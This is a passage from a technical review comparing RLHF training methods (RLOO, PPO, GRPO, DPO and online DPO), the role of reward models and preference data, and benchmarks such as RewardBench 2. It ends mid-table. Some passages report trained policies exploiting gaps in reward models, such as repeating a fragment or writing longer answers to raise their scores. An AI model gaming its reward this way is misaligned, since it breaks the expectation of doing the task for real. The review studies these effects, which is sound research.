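RLOO also beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning at every sample size, by an average of 5.2 points with two samples and 2.4 with four. It was also less sensitive to errors in the scores. Adding random noise to the rewards reduced the reward that rejection sampling achieved much more than it reduced RLOO's. Rejection sampling trains only on the top-scoring response, so it depends on the reward model picking the right one, whereas RLOO uses all of the responses in its update.

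The results are strong evidence that simple methods can work, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse. On the dialogue data, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. Answers that short probably mean that training went wrong, and that run produced PPO's largest win-rate deficit. The smallest deficit could be due to chance, since the difference between two win rates on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

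PPO has also done better elsewhere. Huang and colleagues reached a win rate of nearly 80% with PPO, using a Pythia model of the same size and the same summarisation data. This is about as good as RLOO's 77.9%, although the judges were different. Careful implementation may therefore close much of the gap, but the simpler methods have fewer details to get wrong.

All the win rates came from GPT-4, and Ahmadian and colleagues didn't check them against human judgements. They also didn't study whether the methods differ in over-optimisation, so a method that raises the reward model's score faster might also start making the outputs worse sooner.

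### Seventeen algorithms

A year later, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms on the same two kinds of task, summarising Reddit posts and continuing dialogues. The starting policy was Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, fine-tuned for each task.

The experiments used two sources of reward. One was a learned reward model, also with 2 billion parameters. The other, used only for summaries, was a fixed rule that rewarded overlap with a reference summary and applied a length penalty. Within each experiment, every algorithm started from the same policy and used the same reward.

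To give each algorithm a fair chance, the team tried three values each for the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and one setting specific to the algorithm. The project took over 3,500 training runs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the best version of each policy with the starting policy on 200 prompts. These comparisons covered only the runs with the learned reward model.

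| Method | Wins on summaries | Wins on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Deep Q-networks | 35% | 42% |

PPO improved on the starting policy but ranked in the middle of the optimisers tested. GRPO beat it by 17 points on summaries and 9 on dialogue. Deep Q-networks, an older reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, made the policy worse on both tasks. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter when some of the alternatives suit language models badly.

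The order among the leading methods is less certain. With 200 prompts, a difference between two methods has a standard error of almost 5 points, so GRPO's lead over REINFORCE with a baseline on summaries could be due to chance. The ranking also changed with the task, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning did 10 points worse on dialogue than on summaries. Spangher and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy at 70%, which adds uncertainty.

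PPO may again have been at a disadvantage. The third setting varied for PPO was the temperature, which controls how random the sampled text is. The search didn't vary the clipping range, λ or the value model's learning rate, the settings that make PPO harder to tune. The third setting for GRPO was the number of responses per prompt, and its best versions used 10 or 20. The study is a reasonable guide to what a developer would get from each method with limited tuning, but it doesn't show how good PPO can be.

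Spangher and colleagues suggest that PPO does poorly because both clipping and the KL penalty restrain the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that clipping rarely took effect and that removing it changed little. The two studies used different models and settings, so both could be right, but neither isolates the reason PPO did worse in the other.

A few policies in the study scored well while repeating the same output, and one summary consisted of the fragment "increa" over and over. These failures had nothing to do with which algorithm is best on average. Spangher and colleagues attribute the high rewards partly to gaps in their reward models.

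### Stability with other kinds of reward

Studies from 2026 complicate the claim that PPO is secondary, although two of the most relevant didn't use a model of human preferences. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared three optimisers for training language models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched a known one.

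| Method | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 3B | Searches per question, 7B | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 43.7% | 32.8% | 1.35 | Stable |
| GRPO | 43.3% | 31.5% | 1.44 | Often collapsed |
| PPO | 42.2% | 29.7% | 1.97 | Stable |

GRPO's reward often collapsed during training, while PPO and REINFORCE improved steadily. GRPO's reported accuracy was still higher than PPO's at both sizes. The team saved a copy of the model every 100 steps, so this accuracy may come from a copy saved before a collapse. A developer who monitors training and keeps good copies could therefore get a strong policy from an unstable method, but would have to expect some runs to fail.

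Xu and colleagues blame the instability on GRPO's baseline. When an agent searches several times before answering, its attempts at one question can differ greatly, which makes the average of a small group a noisy baseline. They attribute PPO's extra searches to its value model, which has trouble predicting a reward given only at the end of a long process. Their explanation for REINFORCE's success is less convincing. They say it works without such a baseline, but their listed settings sample five responses per question to estimate one. The method was probably closer to RLOO, and if so, averaging over a group can't by itself explain why GRPO collapsed.

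How often a developer reuses each batch of samples also affects stability. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and varied the number of passes over each batch. More passes produced faster gains at first, followed by larger and larger updates. With eight or more passes, training collapsed for most of the models despite GRPO's clipping. This fits with the earlier finding that clipping hardly matters, because that finding came from training in which the policy changed little between batches. Reusing samples saves time because generating them is slow, but it takes training outside the conditions in which the simpler methods have looked safe.

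A different experiment found almost no difference between PPO and GRPO. *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reason in the style of several models debating a problem. It used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, not just the finished response. It kept this reward model fixed while training policies with both optimisers on four datasets, and compared them on two tests, one of school mathematics and one of medical questions. PPO was ahead in six of the eight comparisons, but never by more than 0.7 percentage points, and GRPO needed much less computation.

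The paper gives two conflicting accounts of this experiment. PPO was slightly more accurate in one, which matches the reported numbers, while GRPO was more accurate and more stable in the other. The descriptions of PPO also differ. One includes a learned value model, while the other calculates the advantage as the score minus the average for the prompt, divided by the standard deviation, which is GRPO's formula. If the experiment used that version, the two methods were nearly the same and their results should be close.

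The clearest recent evidence that the optimiser matters comes from training with a learned reward model. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared GRPO with DPPO, a variant of PPO that replaces the usual clipping with a limit based on how far the policy's distribution has moved. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, DPPO raised the reward substantially faster than GRPO and to a higher final level.

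This is evidence that reasonable optimisers don't all reach the same result, at least within a normal training run. It also suggests that how an algorithm limits its updates can matter, even if PPO's particular method adds little. But the higher reward is the reward model's own score, and the two policies may have moved different distances from the reference model to get it. The Qwen3 model trained with DPPO had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers. That result shows that DPPO produced a good policy, but not how much of its higher reward relative to GRPO came from better answers.

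## Training on the comparisons without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It needs no reward model, no value model and no sampling during training. According to Lambert, it came into wide use after developers found suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates.

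If DPO can produce an equally good policy without a reward model, it's hard to see how the reward model could be the most important part of RLHF.

### From the best policy to a loss

Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Developers usually have a reward and want the best policy for it. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the equation to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. The obstacle is the normalising term Z(x), which is infeasible to compute.

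The Bradley–Terry loss only uses the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Since β log Z(x) is the same for both, it cancels:

r_w − r_l = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

Putting this difference into the usual loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l), gives the DPO loss. The only model outputs this loss needs are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses, which both models can calculate directly. The term β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward for a response.

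Suppose a labeller has chosen between two summaries of the gymnastics post, and β = 0.1. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the numbers might look like this:

| | Preferred summary | Rejected summary |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −30 | −28 |
| Log-probability, policy | −29 | −31 |
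| Difference | 1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gap between the implicit rewards is 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% chance that people prefer the first summary, so the loss is −log 0.60, or 0.51. The next update raises the log-probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy already ranks confidently and correctly get little weight in the update, as with an ordinary reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

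When β is small, the policy's probabilities have to change a lot to fit the comparisons. Predicting an 80% preference requires an implicit reward gap of 1.39 between the two summaries. At β = 0.1, this means the ratio of the preferred summary's probability to the rejected one's must be about a million times higher under the policy than under the reference model.

The loss also depends only on the gap, so it doesn't determine how likely either summary is. If the policy's log-probabilities were −33 and −35, the gap would still be 0.4 and the loss still 0.51, although the preferred summary would be 20 times less likely than before training. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, which the labeller never saw. Something like this happens in practice. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that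 the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely during training, most clearly when the policy trained only on fixed pairs.

### What DPO's success proves

In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. People who compared the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

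The PPO baseline was probably weak, though. Huang and colleagues later reached nearly 80% on the same summarisation task with PPO, using a different judge and starting model. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a public PPO model to beat the base Pythia-2.8B model they had built their DPO policy from, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 instead.

These results could mean that the reward model is dispensable. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong argument for this before examining what the argument misses. A reward model learns about people's preferences only from the labels, so training through it can lose information but can't add any. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss can matter. If the reward model can't represent the true reward but the policy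 model can represent the best policy, DPO finds that policy given unlimited data, while RLHF may not. The paper points to InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

DPO can also be read as keeping the reward model and removing the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses. DPO therefore fits the same Bradley–Terry model to the same labels and stores the result in the policy's probabilities. Problems with those labels affect DPO too. In the Pell Grant example, DPO would train the chatbot to leave the grant out, just as RLHF would.

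The mathematics fits the second reading better: DPO's success is evidence that PPO is replaceable, but little evidence about whether learning a good reward matters. The proof shows which rewards a policy can represent, but not how well it learns them from a limited number of comparisons. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's implicit reward fits the training pairs about as well as a separate reward model does but is less accurate on new pairs, especially when they differ from the training data.

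### A better-tuned PPO

Both readings assume that DPO matches PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that it doesn't when PPO is well tuned.

Their theoretical argument concerns responses outside the preference data. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the only comparison in the data ranks A above B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero, however the policy divides the rest between A and C. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore minimizes the DPO loss. PPO can't produce this policy because its KL penalty would be infinite.

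Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it. The proof assumes that both methods reach their optimum exactly, and real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. The proof shows that DPO can go wrong in this way, but not how often it does.

A small experiment shows the same weakness without those assumptions. With eight prompts, eight possible responses and labels for only some pairs, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also scored some responses outside the data too highly. But PPO samples its own responses during training, so the KL penalty applied to those overscored responses and kept them rare.

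Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks. On a dataset of helpfulness and safety labels, 55.4% of the DPO policy's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. This was partly because the starting model had been trained on different data and its responses differed from those in the pairs. Fine-tuning that model first on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's share of safe responses to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO, with a reward model labelling new responses from the policy, then raised it to 99.9%, though the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's.

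The difference was smaller in ordinary dialogue. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. PPO's advantage was much larger in programming, where test cases determined the reward. The table shows results for a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark and on the harder CodeContests benchmark.

| Method | APPS, introductory | CodeContests |
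|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | not tested | 0.0% |
| Repeated rounds of DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

DPO's score of zero reflects a training failure, since the model wrote a lot of meaningless code. It had trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, which it might never have written itself. The repeated rounds on APPS used the model's own programs and still made it worse. Test cases measure correctness almost perfectly, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain these results, and the method of optimisation made a real difference.

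PPO's own settings also mattered. Xu and colleagues added three changes one at a time: normalising the advantages, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model towards the policy instead of keeping it frozen. The dialogue scores come from a reward model that they didn't use in training.

| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% |
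| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Basic PPO cut the programming score by more than half, but with the three changes PPO raised it. In dialogue the changes made little difference, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. PPO's lead over DPO in dialogue therefore didn't depend on careful tuning and must have come from something all the PPO runs shared.

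### Fresh samples and the loss

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, but it also uses a separate reward model and learns from the policy's current responses instead of a fixed dataset. Online DPO makes it possible to test these differences separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
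3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, then writes new responses.

This brings back the reward model but still needs no value model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and different versions of DPO. All the methods used the same reward model for general requests, and a program checked the answers for mathematics. Offline DPO trained only on responses from the starting model. Every ten training steps, "semi-online" DPO updated the model that wrote the responses. The first two columns of results are a GPT-4 judge's scores on general requests, and the last is accuracy on a mathematics test.

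| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 81.6 | 61.1 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 58.1% |

Online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval, although both use the same loss. Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses, but their scores were much closer, and GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with a newer judge. Offline DPO also used the reward model's labels here, so the large gain came from using the reward model on fresh responses, not just from having one.

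In mathematics, updating the model that generates the responses only every 100 steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, but for general requests the 100-step interval made training unstable. The online policies also raised their scores by writing long answers, which the reward model favored, so the team corrected for length when choosing which saved copy of each model to test.

Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion with a close relative of DPO. They treated the preferences of an 11-billion-parameter model as ground truth and used its labels to train smaller policies, either directly (offline) or by training a smaller preference model to label new responses (online). Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same distance from the reference model. They tried many settings for offline training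 and only one for online training, so tuning is unlikely to explain the gap.

They then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. This policy learned from the same responses and labels, but on three of the datasets it did little better than one trained offline in the ordinary way. Fresh samples therefore seem to help because they match what the policy currently tends to write, and not just because they add variety.

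A language model can supply the fresh labels in place of a reward model trained on human comparisons. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo and colleagues, 2024), a language model given written instructions chose between the policy's responses during training. In several tasks, people preferred the results to those of both offline methods and RLHF. Training still required a way to judge the policy's new responses, which a fixed set of human comparisons can't provide.

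### Is judging easier than writing?

Fresh samples help a lot when a reward model labels them, which is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same comparisons that offline DPO uses. Its labels contain no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, optimisation is exact, and the policy can represent that solution.

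They then tried to reproduce this equality in practice by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and trained on the same human labels. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post and trained on the best and worst. Online DPO still beat offline DPO by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the labels or only a fraction of them. A round of online training also improved a policy trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

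Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **More training.** Both versions took the same number of gradient steps.
- **More examples.** Adding prompts nearly tripled the online training set but barely improved the result.
- **Broader data for the reward model.** Online training still improved the offline policy when all the comparisons came from the SFT model.

They propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to recognise that a finished summary includes the man's age and his question about gymnastics. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the network has to learn how good each next word is, given everything that might follow. A separate reward model can learn a simple rule from a few comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that follows it. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including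 many that don't follow any simple rule.

This predicts that online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested it in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which require very little planning, and online DPO's advantage shrank to about 1 point. They then replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with the human-written one. To judge by that rule, a network must be able to predict the human summary, so judging is no easier than writing. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

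Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. They prove that an implicit reward model can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to generate the correct ones. The implicit reward depends on the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, so a correct answer can get a high reward while remaining extremely rare. If a correct answer's probability rises from one in a billion to three in a billion while the wrong answers become slightly less likely, the implicit reward ranks the correct answer first, but the policy will almost never generate it.

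An implicit reward model can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. One experiment showed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be much harder than checking one. The implicit reward model identified the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but it couldn't produce any correct routes.

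Razin and colleagues think implicit reward models rely too heavily on exact words. At each point in a response, the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so making "agree" more likely can make "concur" less likely, even though they mean the same thing. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

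In the clearest test, an ordinary reward model and an implicit one both learned to score responses that agreed with a statement above ones that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary model stayed perfect, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. With real chat data, ordinary reward models also did better on paraphrased and translated responses. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, implicit reward models did as well or better.

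This account could also explain Swamy and colleagues' results. There are few ways to phrase a two-word summary, and ROUGE-L rewards exact word matches, so a model that relies on wording would lose little in either test. The two explanations are also partly compatible, because Swamy and colleagues make a claim about how many comparisons a network needs, while Razin and colleagues show what it can learn in principle.

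Shi and colleagues prove that learning a separate reward model can require less data than DPO. Suppose the true reward depends on only 10 of 1,000 features. Ignoring constant factors, the error of a reward model trained to favour simple rules can shrink roughly in proportion to 69/n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than 1,000/n. DPO can't take advantage of the reward's simplicity in the same way because its loss mixes the reward with the structure of the policy. They also show that if the policy model can't represent the best policy, RLHF can beat DPO even with unlimited data, and online DPO doesn't always close the gap.

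## Changing the data, the reward model or the algorithm

Researchers can only tell whether preference data and reward models affect the result more than the optimiser does by varying all of them in one setting. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts in turn. They scored each policy on eleven benchmarks in six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They then averaged the six category scores to get an overall score, which was 56.8 for Tülu 2 at the start.

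### Fourteen datasets

The team first trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and this table shows nine of them.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2024) | Users of the site | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
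| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | A language model | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall rating | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, average of several ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

Dataset size was a poor guide to usefulness. HelpSteer has a seventeenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, but did as well. HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback both use the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness.

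Excluding the safety category shrinks the gap between the best and worst datasets from 9.5 points to 5.5. Tülu 2 scored 91.8 on safety before preference training and 58.1 after training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. Most of the improvement from good data was in truthfulness and instruction following, and no dataset changed factuality by more than a point.

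The team also split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses. Training on responses from the strongest, middle and weakest models gave averages of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. They conclude that the quality of the labels matters more than the quality of the responses, but this experiment varied only the responses. The nearest thing to a test of the labels is the comparison between the two versions of UltraFeedback, which differ by 0.7 points.

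### PPO and DPO on the same pairs

The team trained policies with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. No dataset supplied more than 60,908 pairs.

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
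| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO was ahead in all five comparisons, by an average of 0.7 points. If the two methods were equally good, PPO would win all five about 3% of the time, so its lead is probably real. The size of the lead is less certain, because a setup that averaged 62.2 in the main results averaged 61.7 in an appendix, where it is described as the same setup. This suggests that half a point can come from chance.

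The gap was also larger than the average in some categories. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. The whole safety lead comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. In reasoning, PPO's policies were much more likely to write out their steps, which may explain their higher scores. PPO took about three days on UltraFeedback, compared with nine hours for DPO.

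Changing the dataset moved the average by up to 6.3 points under either algorithm, while changing the algorithm moved it by at most 1.2. Without Chatbot Arena, which a team that cares about safety would probably avoid, the range is still 4.3 points for DPO and 4.9 for PPO. The comparison is slightly biased against the algorithms, because the five datasets vary widely in quality while both algorithms are well established. However, moving from DPO to PPO also adds a separate reward model and fresh samples, so the 0.7 points may overstate what the optimiser contributes.

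### A larger reward model

Ivison and colleagues then kept PPO and tried four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one was trained on UltraFeedback alone and the other on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. The best-of-16 column shows the improvement over Tülu 2's ordinary responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 gain | PPO average | PPO, school mathematics |
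|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

Increasing the size of the reward model trained on UltraFeedback from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the best-of-16 gain, from 5.8 to 10.3 points, but raised the PPO-trained policy's average score by only 0.6 points. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average.

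The best-of-16 and PPO figures aren't directly comparable, because the best-of-16 figures cover only the eight benchmarks that need long answers. Individual benchmarks allow a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the larger reward model added 6.5 points to the best-of-16 result and 5 to the PPO result, so most of the improvement carried over to PPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, it added 9.9 points to the best-of-16 result, but the reasoning averages imply that the PPO score fell by about a point.

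One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-16 applies the reward model to the test questions, while a PPO policy gets scores only on its training prompts and has to generalise from them. When the team replaced the UltraFeedback prompts with GSM8K's training questions, the best policy trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model reached 62% on the test, up from 46% for Tülu 2. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, any prompts other than UltraFeedback's gave worse results. Better prompts therefore helped only when the reward model could score the answers accurately. Adding mathematics and coding prompts for general use lowered the overall average by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

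The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model also gave good results with a smaller KL penalty, while policies trained with the smaller reward model got much worse as the penalty shrank. The team used the smaller penalty for the 70-billion-parameter models, so the comparison uses a suitable penalty for each size.

### Whether data counts as part of the reward

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important of the four ingredients, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. This ranking puts the algorithm above the reward model, which seems to contradict the claim that PPO is secondary.

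In their ranking, though, "reward model" means a larger network, or more training data for a reward model that already had good labels. It doesn't include the choice of labels, even though labels affect the policy in a PPO run only through the reward model's scores. The 6.3-point range across the PPO runs therefore comes from training the reward models on different data, plus any effect of the different prompts. Changing some of the prompts moved the average by less than a point, although replacing all of them is a bigger change.

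It makes sense to count the data as part of the reward side, since labels are the main thing developers buy to improve a reward model. If the data is included, the experiments support the claim that the reward side matters more than the algorithm. They don't show that a separate reward model matters, because the choice of data made just as much difference to DPO, which doesn't use one.

If data is counted separately, the effects of the algorithm and the reward model are too close to rank. On UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2 points, as did replacing the worst of the four reward models with the best.

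Most of the benchmarks also measure skills such as coding and arithmetic, but RLHF is mainly for qualities that are a matter of preference. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which does measure preference, the policies trained with the two 70-billion-parameter reward models had win rates of 26.7% and 31.6%. The policy with the higher win rate had the lower overall average, so the choice of benchmarks can change which reward model looks better.

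### What a benchmark score predicts

If a better reward model reliably produced a better policy, developers could compare reward models on a benchmark and skip most of the expensive training runs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder benchmark and tests how well its scores predict downstream performance.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that hadn't appeared in other benchmarks. In most cases the reward model must score one good response above three worse ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Five of the six domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

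The sixth domain, called ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. The domain therefore tests the spacing of the scores as well as their order. If a reward model scores "red" slightly above "green", a policy could learn to always say "red".

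Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-16 results well. The team had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its best-of-16 result was 0.87. The team chose a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference, so the correlation would probably be lower with a stronger model.

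PPO's results were much harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model with 17 reward models and averaged its scores over nine tests. The model scored 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu 3, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
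| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu 3, with other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but improving the reward model helped only up to a point. Raising its benchmark score from 6 to 50 improved the policy by 22 points, while raising it from 50 to 68 made no difference. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the one with the second-lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. The correlation within this group is about −0.26, but nine runs are too few for that to mean much.

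The reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. This is surprising because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Malik and colleagues tried a second KL penalty weight and got the same result. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

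The 17 runs don't establish why the mismatch does so much harm. The Llama-based reward models can't have been bad at judging the starting policy's responses, since they made the best choices among those responses in the best-of-16 test, but their judgements may have become less reliable as the policy changed. Another possible cause is PPO's value model. Ivison and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model, and if this project did the same, the mismatch would have affected the value model too. Part of the problem would then come from PPO, and a method without a value model might avoid that part. None of the runs tested this.

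The runs support the claim that the reward model can matter more than the algorithm. Policies trained with a high-scoring reward model of mismatched origin scored about 4 to 6 points lower than those trained with the average reward model of matching origin, while the best PPO policy scored only 0.4 points higher than the DPO one. But once the reward model was decent and of matching origin, improving its accuracy further made no measurable difference.

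### Cleaned labels and four reward models

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, were more optimistic, concluding that better reward models train better policies. To check HH-RLHF, they first had GPT-4 judge every pair four times without regard to the original labels, and kept the pairs for which it made the same choice at least three times.

In the training set of about 76,000 pairs, GPT-4 consistently agreed with the human label on 51,714 and consistently disagreed on 20,938, or 27%. The team removed about 3,600 other pairs because GPT-4 was evenly split, the preferred response was toxic, the two responses were identical, or one was empty. InstructGPT's trained labellers disagreed with one another about as often as GPT-4 disagreed with the human labels, so many of the disputed labels are probably differences of judgement. The cleaned dataset therefore partly reflects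 agreement with GPT-4.

The team then tested existing reward models on the cleaned data. They used four of about the same size to train Alpaca-7B, an openly available language model, with PPO. Three postgraduates compared the resulting policies' responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned data | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
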